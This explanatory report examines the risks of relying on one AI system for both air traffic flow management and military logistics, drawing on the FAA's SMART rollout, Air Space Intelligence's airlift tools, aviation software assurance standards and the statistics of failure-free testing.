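# Risks of using one general-purpose AI system for air traffic management and military logistics

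## What these systems do and what "one AI system" can mean

Air traffic management organises flights and airspace so that aircraft move safely and without needless delay. Military logistics gets people, fuel, ammunition, food and spare parts to armed forces where and when they need them. Both rely on forecasts of weather and demand to schedule scarce resources such as runways, cargo aircraft and stock. Governments have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of each. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, introduced a planning tool called SMART in 2026. US Transportation Command (Transcom), which moves troops and cargo for the American armed forces, builds AI tools on a commercial software platform.

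A government might want one system for both air traffic management and military logistics because the two jobs look alike. The risk depends on which part of each job the system does and on what "one system" means. The phrase can mean anything from two products made by one company to a single program running on one set of servers.

### A flight, from schedule to landing

Traffic flow management matches the number of flights to the capacity of airports and airspace, hours to months ahead. Months before an evening flight from Chicago to Boston, for example, planners already have to ask whether Boston can handle all the flights that airlines want to land there. The *ATM Operational Concept Document* from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, divides the work into stages. Early planning deals with schedules and seasonal weather. Later planning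 compares projected demand with the staff, runways and airspace that will be available, and the last adjustments respond to actual weather, broken equipment and disrupted schedules. In the United States, the FAA's national command center and units at its regional centers oversee the process, according to AOPA's *Traffic Flow Management*.

FAA's *Traffic Management Initiatives* gives the example of low cloud at Boston, which reduces the number of aircraft that can land each hour. Every flight due there between 18:00 and 22:00 receives a delay through a ground delay program. FAA's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management* describes the method. The command center gives each flight an arrival slot and subtracts the estimated flying time to get a departure time. A flight with a 19:40 slot and two hours to fly leaves at 17:40, so its passengers wait at the gate instead of circling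 near Boston. An airspace flow program does the same for a congested region of sky. The strictest measure is a ground stop, which keeps aircraft on the ground until whoever ordered it releases them.

Mistakes at this stage mostly waste time and money, but they can also add to controllers' workload. If planners expect the cloud to lift at 18:00 and it stays until 21:00, too many aircraft arrive and controllers have to hold or divert them. ICAO says that nobody can accurately predict the weather or its exact effect on capacity, and that planners often have little time to act.

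Once an aircraft is in the air, controllers take over separation, which means keeping it a safe distance from other aircraft, minute by minute. ICAO describes this as a loop of detecting a conflict from current positions and predicted paths, working out a solution, communicating it, and monitoring the result. *Air traffic management system design* treats flow management and air traffic control as two subsystems of the American system and assigns separation to control. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, made the same distinction at the launch of SMART, saying the tool would help traffic coordinators so that controllers could concentrate on separation.

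Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) as a last layer of protection in case separation fails. As an FAA booklet explains, TCAS calculates the time to closest approach by dividing the distance to another aircraft by the speed at which the gap is closing. Two aircraft six nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots are 30 seconds from closest approach. According to FAA slides, a traffic advisory, which helps the crew look for the other aircraft, comes 20 to 48 seconds before closest approach, and a resolution advisory, which recommends a climb, a descent or a level-off, comes 15 to 35 seconds before. The exact times depend on the system's sensitivity setting.

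So software that needs a minute to produce an answer could be good for planning tomorrow's arrivals but useless for avoiding a collision. ICAO's secretariat gave another reason to keep the layers apart in *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003). It argued that collision avoidance must not depend on components used for separation, because it has to work when those components have failed. Separation must also reach its required level of safety without counting the protection added by the collision warning behind it. The international controllers' federation, IFATCA, likewise cautioned designers to respect the differences between the layers. A single AI system serving all the layers would go against this principle even if it performed well in each.

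### A shipment, from forecast to delivery

One task in military logistics is getting a fuel pump for a transport aircraft to a distant base. *Joint Logistics* (2023), the US armed forces' logistics doctrine, divides supply chain management into demand planning, sourcing, production, inventory management and transportation. Planners first estimate how many pumps the base will need. The Defense Logistics Agency, which manages the global supply chain, and the individual services then find the pumps and hold stock. When the base requests a pump, it specifies a required delivery date. Transcom allocates transport, chooses a route and schedules the move, and units at the far end take the pump to the mechanics.

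The demand forecast matters most at the start of this chain, and errors in it take time to show. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a base uses four pumps a week and new ones take three weeks to arrive. Twelve pumps in stock cover the wait. If fighting doubles the rate of use to eight a week, the twelve last a week and a half, and the base has none for the next week and a half. *Joint Logistics* warns that in a major conflict, forces could use supplies faster than the supply chain replaces them.

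Weather affects logistics mainly at the transport stage. Wind affects how much fuel an aircraft must carry, and therefore how much cargo it can take, while a storm can close the airfield at either end. A shipment sent by air is also a flight, and ICAO counts military missions among the users of the air traffic system, so a cargo aircraft crossing civil airspace may run into the same storm and congestion as the airliner to Boston. One bad weather forecast could therefore disrupt both air traffic management and logistics even if they shared no AI.

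Developers are trying to apply AI to most of these steps. Leaders of the Defense Logistics Agency have promoted AI and data analysis for forecasting demand, according to ExecutiveGov's *DLA Director Mark Simerly Discusses AI in Military Logistics* (2026). At a hackathon described in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Forges Decision Advantage through Logistics C2 Hackathon*, one team worked on reporting stock levels, another on predicting needs and a third on routing airlift. These were prototypes, and the account is the Air Force's own.

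Military planners, unlike airlines, also face an enemy who wants to predict their routes. Transcom's commander, Gen. Randall Reed, hopes that AI-savvy troops will help the command move from predictable routing to "randomized push logistics", according to DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026). Civil flow management aims for predictability, since airlines and controllers work better when they know what is coming. Software tuned for one of these jobs may therefore be unsuitable for the other, even if its forecasts are accurate.

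### Kinds of AI system

"AI" covers several sorts of software here, and they go wrong in different ways.

A narrow predictive model estimates one kind of quantity, such as the number of aircraft that will reach Boston between 18:00 and 19:00 or the number of pumps a squadron will use next month. Its developers can compare its forecasts with what happened. It tends to fail when conditions differ from its training data, as they do at the start of a war.

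An optimiser searches for the best plan under stated limits. For a ground delay program, let d_i be the delay given to flight i, c_i the cost of each minute of that delay, and C_t the number of landings possible in period t. The optimiser then looks for delays that

minimise Σ c_i d_i, subject to: arrivals in each period t ≤ C_t.

The value of C_t comes from a forecast. If the forecast allows 30 landings an hour and the weather allows only 20, the supposedly optimal plan sends ten too many aircraft every hour. The costs c_i can also be wrong. If they are the same for every minute of delay, the optimiser gives an urgent medical flight no priority over a holiday charter.

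A general-purpose model is an AI model that is not trained for a single task and is used for many. Large language models, which produce text and computer code, are the most familiar example. Such a model can summarise reports, answer questions about a database, or write the code for an optimiser. It can also produce fluent, confident text that is false, which is known as hallucination. Because users can ask it to do almost anything, tests can cover only a sample of the possible requests.

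A shared platform is one supplier's software adapted to several functions, whether or not it contains a general-purpose model. Transcom, for example, used one during the US war with Iran in 2026. In an interview for *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026), the command's chief data and AI officer, Ryan Samuelson, said that specialists built about 33 apps in two weeks on the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir. One app summarised diplomatic cables, a typical task for a language model. Another reported on the previous day's aircraft and cargo movements.

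In practice, these kinds of AI are combined. A planning tool might use a predictive model for demand, an optimiser for routes and a language model to explain the result to an officer, all on one platform. A buyer who knows only that a tool "uses AI" therefore knows very little about how it could fail. FedScoop describes SMART as predictive AI, which suggests that it uses forecasting models rather than a language model, but the label is not conclusive.

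### Three degrees of sharing

A common-cause failure occurs when several components or functions fail together for the same reason. TCAS is vulnerable to this, even though its designers took care to make it independent of ground control. According to the FAA booklet, it relies on the same transponders (radio devices that reply to radar with an aircraft's identity and altitude) that ground radars use. A transponder that reports the wrong altitude can therefore cause errors by both the controller and TCAS at the same time. If the transponder stops working, TCAS gives no protection against that aircraft.

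For AI in air traffic and logistics, the shared cause depends on what the two functions have in common.

- **The same supplier.** Two agencies buy separate products from one company. A bankruptcy, a contract dispute, a legal ban or a break-in at the company could hit both. The two products need not make the same mistakes, and if one crashes the other may carry on. Replacing both at short notice could be difficult, however. Samuelson told Vincent that not much else on the market could do what Palantir's data layer does.
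- **The same model or code.** Two agencies run separate copies, perhaps in different buildings. A power cut stops only one, but both copies have the same blind spots. A weather pattern that confuses the flow planner could confuse the airlift planner on the same afternoon, and an attacker who finds a trick that works on one copy can try it on the other.
- **The same running service.** Both agencies send requests to one set of servers. A single outage, faulty update or stolen administrator's password can now affect both immediately. So can success, in a sense: a military emergency might flood the service with requests and slow down its answers to civil planners.

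Agencies that share a service usually also share a supplier and code, but they can share one of these without the others. Two companies may build products on the same openly available model, giving the agencies different suppliers but the same blind spots. Copies of a model may come to differ if one agency installs an update before the other does. Two suppliers may also rent space from the same cloud provider without either agency noticing. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) announced that the agency had chosen Air Space Intelligence to supply SMART. Transcom's apps run on Palantir's platform. Having different suppliers does not rule out a shared model or cloud provider.

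### How much authority the software has

The same forecast can be harmless or dangerous depending on how far the software can act on it. At the lowest level of automation, the software only displays information. At the next level, it recommends an action, which a person accepts or rejects (decision support). Above that, it acts unless a person objects in time, and at the highest level it acts on its own.

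Most of the tools described so far sit in the lower half. FAA staff review SMART's recommendations and local managers may decline them, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*. Transcom's daily summary only displays information, but it still has influence because the commander may never ask about a late shipment that it leaves out. Samuelson said the summary takes about 15 seconds to produce, a job that used to take a team of four or five people hours.

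The line between recommending and acting can also be unclear. The U.S. Air Force describes its prototype tools in one place as "recommending" airlift routes and in another as "automating" the routing. Time pressure makes the distinction even less clear. A TCAS resolution advisory is formally a recommendation, but the pilot has seconds to respond, and the system's calculations assume that the pilot will comply. The FAA booklet notes that pilots manoeuvred in the opposite direction to the advice in a near-collision in Japan in 2001 and a fatal collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. A manager with a day to consider a new departure schedule is much freer to reject it.

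### Reasons for confidence, and what to do without the system

Assurance is the evidence and review that justify confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. TCAS went through a long assurance process. Developers ran millions of computer simulations. In 1982 Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 900 hours on scheduled services with the displays hidden from the pilots. This arrangement, called shadow operation, let engineers study the warnings without affecting the flights. Piedmont's pilots could not see the displays and follow the advice until 1987, when the system was flown for about another 1,200 hours.

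A safety case is a written argument, based on such evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. For a tool that proposes departure times, the argument might be that the tool cannot bring two aircraft too close together, because it changes only their departure times and controllers keep them apart whenever they leave. The evidence would include tests of the limits on how many flights the tool can send into one area. The conditions would include working radar and enough controllers. None of this would apply to the same software choosing airlift routes in a war, where the hazards and conditions are different. A second agency that adopts the tool needs its own safety case.

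A fallback is the system or procedure that takes over when the main one fails or is switched off. In flow management, a crude but effective fallback is to keep aircraft on the ground. The FAA paused flights across the Northeast in September 2026 after a construction crew cut a fibre line in New Jersey and caused a telecommunications outage, FedScoop reported.

### Wrong answers, late answers and no answer

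A fallback helps most when the main system visibly stops, and much less when it gives a wrong answer, because somebody first has to notice the error. The time available to notice it and the harm a delay causes vary a good deal between functions.

In flow management, a wrong answer causes needless delay or too many arrivals, and staff often have hours to spot it. A late answer can be useless even if it is correct, because a new departure time doesn't help once the aircraft has left. If no answer comes, planners can fall back on a ground stop, which is expensive but keeps aircraft safely on the ground.

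Separation leaves much less room for error, because aircraft in the air cannot stop and wait. A wrong instruction can create a conflict, and so can a late one, because a turn that would have been safe two minutes ago may now lead towards another aircraft. If a separation tool stops responding, a controller has to take over at once and needs an up-to-date picture of the traffic to do it. A late collision warning is little better than none, but a missing warning matters only if separation has already failed. Wrong advice from a collision warning system can cause harm by itself. The safety studies in the FAA booklet found that TCAS would cause some critical near-collisions, although the total with TCAS would be less than a tenth of the total without it.

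A wrong supply forecast may go unnoticed for weeks until stock runs out, and by then the agency has already based its orders on it. A late forecast delays the order and every later step. If there is no forecast, planners can reuse last month's figures, which is tolerable in peacetime but works poorly in the first weeks of a war.

In airlift, a late plan means cargo misses its required delivery date. If there is no plan, staff must return to slower manual work, which is possible only if the unit still has people who know how to do it. A wrong plan can send cargo to the wrong airfield or put an aircraft on a route that an enemy is watching. DefenseScoop reports that Reed warned of enemies deliberately causing wrong answers by manipulating algorithms until logisticians make "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence".

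## What public records of deployed systems show

Most public information about SMART comes from the FAA, from Air Space Intelligence (ASI), which built it, and from members of Congress who want the FAA to pause it. ASI also sells planning software for American military airlift and supply. One company is therefore already working on both air traffic management and military logistics, and the question is whether its products have anything in common besides their supplier.

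### What the FAA bought

The FAA did not publicize SMART at first. Before the award, the aviation news outlet The Air Current reported that Bedford was personally leading the project and that Palantir, Thales and ASI were competing for it. ASI, a Boston startup, won in June 2026. Its 12-year contract is worth about $875 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*.

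That sum pays for both SMART and Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), though news reports often give it as the price of SMART alone. FMDS will replace the ageing system that collects aircraft positions and planned routes, and managers at the national command center will use it to adjust schedules and routes. The FAA calls SMART an enhancement within FMDS. Guisbond reported that SMART will use FMDS data and that the FAA wants SMART fully in place by the end of 2028.

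On 16 June, shortly before the contract award, FAA adviser Steve Fulton said that key functions still needed to be defined, according to CAPA's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026). He promised a "bounded introduction", limited to flights at 24,000 feet and above. The FAA started limited operations on 21 September, three months after announcing the contract, with flights at Washington's three main airports: Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington.

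ASI could probably move that fast because it already had a similar product. KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* compares SMART to Flyways AI, which ASI built for airline dispatchers, the staff who plan each flight's route. Alaska Airlines and other carriers use Flyways AI, which is some evidence that the software works from day to day. But dispatchers look for the best routes for one airline's flights, and those routes may not work when the FAA has to route everyone's flights at once.

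The similarity also affects how well airlines can check the FAA's planning. If SMART and Flyways use the same forecasting model, an airline and the FAA could both favour a route because of the same mistake. It is unclear from the FAA's contract announcement and its fact sheet on SMART whether the two systems share a model.

### From a forecast to a changed route

SMART combines about 200 streams of data. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) lists weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing among them. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* adds airport capacity and air traffic control communications.

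SMART puts 200 data streams in one place, which spares planners from switching between screens and spreadsheets. That was one of the FAA's reasons for buying the system. With so many streams, some input will often be missing. If each stream worked 99.9% of the time (an invented figure) and failed independently of the others, all 200 would be working only about 82% of the time (0.999^200 ≈ 0.82). How SMART handles missing or outdated inputs therefore matters on ordinary days as well as in emergencies, but the FAA's announcement and fact sheet do not cover it.

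Several groups of people stand between a forecast and a changed flight. Suppose SMART predicts that storms will block the usual route into Reagan National at 17:00. Specialists at a SMART center in Washington review the data and send a recommendation to the command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The command center passes it to the facilities that handle the affected airspace, and local managers decide whether to act on it, as Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route*, describes. The SMART center has staff around the clock, according to Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*

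This chain of reviewers should catch advice that looks wrong to an experienced planner, such as a route through closed airspace. It is less likely to catch advice that looks right because everyone is reading the same bad data. According to the FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, one of the agency's goals is a single shared picture of schedules, weather and capacity. If a storm is moving faster than that picture shows, three groups of reviewers could approve the recommendation without adding an independent check.

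For now, SMART works alongside the FAA's existing systems, so planners can compare the two. Comparing them will become harder once FMDS replaces the old traffic flow system, because one company's software will supply both the recommendation and much of the data that planners would use to question it.

### The first results

On 10 November the FAA extended SMART to the airspace of all 22 en route centers, which manage high-altitude traffic across the country. The agency also said that 180 flights had taken new routes with the tool's help since September, saving an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel each, as Pope reported.

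That comes to 30 hours and roughly 14,000 gallons over 50 days, with three or four rerouted flights a day. These figures are modest but plausible for a limited trial. It is hard to conclude much more, because the reported results are only a count and two averages, with no explanation of how the FAA calculated the savings.

The main gap is the lack of a comparison group. Saying that a reroute saved ten minutes requires an estimate of how long the flight would have taken otherwise. The FAA might have based that estimate on the airline's original flight plan. But dispatchers and traffic managers were sending flights around storms long before SMART existed, and they would probably have changed some of these plans anyway. If they would have saved seven of those ten minutes without SMART, then SMART saved three.

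A better test would show planners SMART's advice on randomly chosen days and compare delays on those days with delays on the other days. It would count all flights, including those that nobody rerouted, because an aircraft moved out of one crowded area enters another and may delay flights there.

The average could also hide failures. If 170 flights saved 12 minutes each and the other ten lost 24 minutes each, the average saving would still be ten minutes. (These numbers are invented too, but nothing in the published results excludes them.)

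The FAA also did not say how many recommendations planners rejected. Accepting 180 out of 200 would show that planners found the tool useful, but accepting 180 out of 2,000 would mean that most of its advice was wrong, late or not worth the trouble. Even a very high acceptance rate would not prove that the advice was good, since reviewers might have stopped checking it.

The results include no measure of safety. FedScoop reported at the launch that the FAA meant the tool to cut delays and cancellations, not to improve safety, which may explain the omission. But the tool could send more aircraft into an area than the controllers there can comfortably handle. The FAA could count how often that happened and how often controllers had to undo a reroute.

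The figures also cover only part of SMART's job. The FAA wants it to help adjust schedules days, weeks and even months ahead, which a count of reroutes barely measures. The figures come from 50 days in autumn, so they can't show how the tool performs during summer thunderstorms or over a full winter. Duffy, the transportation secretary, seemed to accept this at the launch, when he told travellers to look for gradual improvement the following summer.

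### The dispute over testing

Lawmakers had asked about many of these gaps before the FAA published any results. On 9 October more than two dozen of them asked Duffy and Bedford in a letter to pause SMART. They understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national rollout. According to the text released by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), they asked what data the FAA would track, which measures would count as success and who would conduct the evaluation. They also asked which AI models SMART uses and how it performs in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages.

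Some of their questions were about whether controllers and traffic specialists could override a recommendation after local leaders had accepted it, and whether the FAA recorded such cases. Without that record, the FAA could not calculate the rejection rate.

The lawmakers also asked for a signed safety risk document and for the government's decision on whether SMART is "high-impact" AI. A White House budget office memorandum puts AI used in traffic control systems in that category. Agencies must test high-impact AI before deployment, train its operators and assess its impact, with independent review. The FAA describes SMART as a planning layer, so officials could argue that it falls outside the category. If the government had decided that it does, the lawmakers wanted the reasoning in writing.

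The choice of Washington was also controversial. Its airspace is among the busiest in the country, and 67 people died in 2025 when an airliner and a military helicopter collided near Reagan National. Busy airspace produces useful data quickly, but it leaves controllers less room to recover from an error. Several lawmakers wanted to know why the FAA had not begun somewhere simpler.

The lawmakers had heard from unnamed sources that frontline staff learned of the launch only days in advance, or not at all. The controllers' union said on launch day that it had not been involved in designing, testing or implementing SMART and so could not speak to its effect on controllers, according to Texas Public Radio's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). The FAA therefore launched the tool without the union's help in looking for problems, although controllers have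 to handle the traffic that results from SMART's advice. This is not evidence that the tool has caused harm.

United's chief executive said SMART could significantly reduce delays and cancellations in bad weather, and Delta's said his company was helping to develop it, ExecutiveGov reported. But the lawmakers cited a Politico report in which airline officials said the tool was not yet ready to transform flight operations.

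The FAA and ASI mostly replied that people remain in charge. Phillip Buckendorf, ASI's chief executive, told KUNR that the machine never makes a decision. Duffy called it essentially "dumb AI", according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. These replies address the fear that software will direct aircraft by itself, but they don't show that its advice is good or that a busy reviewer would notice bad advice. Missed errors are a real concern because the FAA is thousands of controllers short.

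*Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that Rep. Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, said a talk with Bedford had eased some of his worries. A week later he still helped lead the October letter. He wanted feedback from controllers and independently verified tests, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*.

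On 13 October, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review both SMART and FMDS. They wanted auditors to examine the FAA's safety risk assessments, its plans for testing and certification, and whether it had set measurable standards for reliability. They gave no deadline. In late November, *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) still described the audit only as requested.

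GAO's *AIR TRAFFIC CONTROL SYSTEMS* (2026), published a week before SMART's launch, found that the FAA had not developed a reliable cost estimate or an integrated schedule for its wider modernisation program. This is a reason to doubt the program's budget and timetable, but not the accuracy of SMART's forecasts.

The national expansion on 10 November came 50 days into the planned 90. According to Davis, officials said phased testing, employee training and assessments had come first. Pope noted, however, that the FAA's announcement did not answer the October questions. Two weeks later, 24 House Democrats complained that they still had no substantive information showing that the FAA had properly validated the system.

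The congressional Democrats also cited reports that the FAA might have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace of deployment. These remain allegations. Their letter also mentioned a nationwide ground stop on 13 November, but the FAA blamed a telecommunications failure and ruled out SMART as a contributor. The Democrats' questions about data, errors and benchmarks need answers, even though the party has political reasons to criticise a Republican administration.

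Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December, after the expansion, that the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. He said the agency had expanded the tool because people in the industry wanted to test it on routes outside the capital region.

That is a sensible reason for a broader trial, but including every center at once left the FAA with no region to compare against. While SMART operated only around Washington, the rest of the country could serve as a rough comparison. Now the FAA would have to withhold SMART's advice on some days or routes to get one. Expanding to a few centers at a time would have let more airlines try the tool while leaving other regions for comparison.

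At the hearing, Rep. Hank Johnson asked which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand. Bedford replied that the FAA had embedded a safety officer in the effort and that the tool was separate from controllers' systems. He named no specific benchmarks. Setting benchmarks in advance is important because almost any trial will produce some favourable number officials can cite afterwards.

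As an example of what SMART might do, Bedford described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find routes around it. The FAA could test this by replaying the data available that day and checking what SMART would have recommended, and how early. It should also replay days on which SMART would have predicted a storm that never arrived, since unnecessary reroutes also waste time and fuel.

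### Whether SMART is generative

Davis reported that SMART uses predictive AI and machine learning rather than generative AI, which produces new text, images or code. The lawmakers who wrote to GAO worried that SMART could "hallucinate safety-critical information", but that problem is associated with language models, and SMART may not be capable of it.

The FAA's documents support the first half of that claim. The agency's fact sheet describes using AI to analyse schedules, weather and capacity and to predict traffic flows. FedScoop reported that the FAA's launch press release used the phrase "predictive AI". But the fact sheet does not name the models or rule out a generative component. A language model could, for instance, write up a forecast in plain English without contradicting the FAA's description, though there is no evidence that SMART contains one.

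Confirming that a model is purely predictive would not show that its predictions are correct. If it places a storm 40 miles too far east, the map on planners' screens will look just as convincing as a correct one.

### The same supplier in military logistics

Air Space Intelligence (ASI) was already working for the US Air Force when the FAA hired it. Air Mobility Command, which operates the Air Force's transport and tanker aircraft, uses an ASI application called NITMRE-Geo. The software helps staff monitor missions, improve plans and develop complete options for carrying out a task. The command flies thousands of missions a year, and plans often change while aircraft are under way. In October 2025, the company announced that the application was moving into full production (Air Space Intelligence, *ASI and U.S. Air Force accelerate partnership for NITMRE-GEO*, 2025).

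The company wrote that the application's AI features "autonomously power core operational workflows". This may only mean that the software updates its displays and options without being asked. It could also mean that some steps take effect without a person's approval, which would give the software more authority than SMART has. The company did not say in its announcement which steps need approval.

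The second product is the Joint Sustainment Decision Tool. In February 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, awarded ASI a prototype contract for it, according to Air Space Intelligence's *ASI Awarded Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) Prototype OTA for AI-Enabled Joint Sustainment* (2026). The tool will propose plans to commanders whose supply lines are under attack. If an enemy closes a port, for example, it might compare flying in a little fuel now with shipping more a week later, and estimate how long units could keep operating under each plan.

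There is much less public evidence for these tools than for SMART. ASI says NITMRE-Geo has shown measurable value but gives no measurements. It also reports that the Air Force's chief of staff praised the program, which suggests the customer was satisfied but does not show how often the program's advice was right. The sustainment tool was announced at the start of its project, so the announcement includes no results.

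All three products have the same supplier, but it is less clear whether they share code. ASI describes NITMRE-Geo as an adaptation of commercially proven software, and it is configuring its commercial software for the sustainment tool. Buckendorf also used the phrase "commercially proven technology" when the FAA announced its contract. "Commercially proven" is a marketing phrase, and none of these announcements identifies a shared component or model, though it would be natural for a small company to reuse code across such similar products.

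The FAA fact sheet describes SMART as cloud-based but does not name the cloud provider, and ASI's two military announcements do not mention hosting. The products could run in entirely separate places or share some services.

These details determine whether one bug could spoil civil reroutes and airlift plans on the same day. Even if the products share nothing but the company, ASI could have too few engineers to help both customers in a crisis. To find out what the products share, the FAA and the Air Force could ask ASI which models, major code components and hosting providers each one uses.

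Palantir lost the FAA contract to ASI. If it had won, the FAA would still have shared a supplier with military logistics, because Palantir supplies the platform that Transcom used for its apps during the war with Iran. With so few companies competing for this work, separate agencies can come to depend on the same one without anyone planning it.

None of these American records shows one general-purpose model running traffic flow management, airlift and supply planning. The FAA describes SMART as forecasting software. ASI's military announcements mention optimisation and machine learning, but no language model. Transcom's app for summarising diplomatic cables is the most likely use of a general-purpose model so far, but summarising cables is a much smaller task than planning an airlift.

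## How much evidence a safety claim needs

Whether 180 reroutes are enough evidence for SMART depends on what the FAA wants to claim about it. A few hundred good results can support the claim that the tool usually gives usable advice, but the claim that it almost never gives dangerous advice would need more data than any trial could collect. Engineers who build aviation safety software therefore also rely on evidence from how they design and check the program.

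### From a hazard to a tested line of code

A widely used standard for software in ground-based air traffic systems is DO-278A, *Software Integrity Assurance Considerations for Communication, Navigation, Surveillance and Air Traffic Management* (2011), from the American standards body RTCA. The European counterpart is ED-109A. DO-278A gives developers objectives to meet, and they have more to do when a failure could cause more harm.

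Engineers first ask what could happen if a function stopped or gave a wrong answer. They classify the outcome by severity, and that class determines the assurance level (AL). According to a note by LDRA, which sells software testing tools, catastrophic hazards require AL1, the strictest level, hazardous ones AL2, major ones AL3 and minor ones AL5, while functions with no effect on safety get AL6. AL4 has no counterpart in DO-178C, the companion standard for software on board aircraft.

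For example, if a tool that assigns landing slots at Boston lets in too many aircraft, controllers have to hold or divert some of them. If a safety team calls this a major hazard, AL3 applies. The team then writes a requirement, such as "the tool shall never assign more landings to a 15-minute period than the airport's declared capacity". Programmers split it into smaller requirements, which might cover what the tool does if capacity falls after it has assigned the slots, and what it does if the capacity figure is missing.

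Developers link each small requirement to specific lines of code and specific tests. For the capacity rule, testers would try a schedule at the limit, one that exceeds it by one flight, and one with no capacity figure. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes the same practice for aircraft, where developers must connect the software's behaviour to documented requirements, test each requirement, and check what happens with invalid inputs and failed equipment. EUROCONTROL's *ESARR 6*, a European safety requirement for ground-based air traffic software, also includes rules on tracing requirements.

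Reviewers can follow these links from requirements to code and back. If a requirement has no code, the function is unfinished. It is more worrying to find code with no requirement, because it may do something nobody has analysed.

An assurance level is a list of work to do, not a measured failure rate. The signed safety risk document that lawmakers requested for SMART would show which hazards the FAA considered and how serious it thought they were, which are the first steps in setting an assurance level.

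### Where a general-purpose model breaks the chain

Suppose the agency gives the same job to a language model. A planner types that Boston can take 30 landings an hour from 18:00 and asks for new departure times.

The hazard has not changed, and the team can still write the capacity rule, but the rest of the specification is harder to write. An optimiser built for this task can do only a few things, so its developers can write a requirement for each. The language model will also respond to the planner's questions about which airline should suffer most, or whether a runway listed as closed is really closed. Nobody wrote requirements for those answers, but a planner might act on them.

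Requirements are also harder to trace to code in a language model. A reviewer can point to the lines in the optimiser that compare landings with capacity, but training spreads whatever a language model has learned about capacity over billions of numbers, and no small group of them corresponds to the rule. This affects all machine learning to some degree. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a draft standard by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, the machine develops the detailed design of a learned model, and engineers cannot trace that design directly to what the system is meant to do.

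Safety engineers cannot tell where a language model's recommendation came from. *Building Trust in the Skies* (2026), a paper on language models for aviation safety, treats this as a violation of the traceability that standards like DO-178C demand. Adding sources to the answers would solve only part of the problem. A source lets an engineer check one answer, but it does not connect the model's design to a requirement, and engineers would need that connection to have confidence in answers nobody has checked yet.

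Developers of a narrow predictive model can partly substitute for tracing code by showing that the training data were correct and covered the conditions in which the model will work. A forecast of Boston arrivals, for example, might use wind, visibility, the hour and the filed flight plans. Its developers can list the range of each, look for gaps in the data, such as too few snowstorms, and forbid use outside those ranges. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of a guidance paper by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), reports that the agency regards such a declared range of conditions as a "proxy" for traceability.

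A model that accepts any text has no defined range of inputs to test. Even if planners used only 1,000 different words and wrote only 20-word messages, there would be 10^60 possible messages. Most would be nonsense, but testers would have no simple way to list the sensible ones. A government that buys a general-purpose model may also be unable to inspect the training data, and the supplier did not choose those data specifically for Boston's runways.

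A language model can also give different answers to two wordings of the same instruction. One planner might write "cap Boston at 30 an hour from 18:00" and another "no more than 30 Boston landings per hour after 6 pm". A successful test of the first message is only weak evidence that the model will handle the second correctly. The optimiser avoids this problem because both planners would type 30 into the same box.

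Finally, the model may change. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) warned that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates and to changes in data quality and operating context. Programmers who alter one function of a conventional program can use the links between requirements, code and tests to work out what to retest. But if a supplier retrains a language model, any answer might change, including answers unrelated to the reason for the update.

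An agency can avoid some of these problems by limiting what the model does. It could freeze one version, replace free text with a fixed form, and accept only answers in a set format. It could also use the model during development instead, to help write the optimiser's code. Engineers could then trace and test that code as if a person had written it, and the model would play no part in daily operations. EASA takes a similar view of AI tools in approved aviation organisations. A tool may not need its own qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but it does if they rely on the output without that check.

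### What a run without failures can prove

If engineers cannot trace a model's behaviour to its design, they might try to compensate by testing it extensively. A short calculation shows how much such testing can establish.

Let p be the unknown probability that a system fails on any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. A system with a high p would be very unlikely to get through many trials, so a clean run lets testers rule out high values. The usual convention is to rule out any p for which a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The limit is where

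(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 100 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3%. The true rate could be far lower, but 100 trials are too few to show that.

The same formula works for hours of operation. If failures occur at a constant rate, T hours without one give an upper bound of about 3/T failures per hour. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in ten million hours, a developer would need 30 million hours without a failure. One installation running day and night would take about 3,400 years to reach that total. Running the software at all 22 of the FAA's en route centers would cut this to roughly 155 years, provided that nobody changed the software and that the centers did not tend to fail on the same days. A single failure would raise the required total to about 47 million hours.

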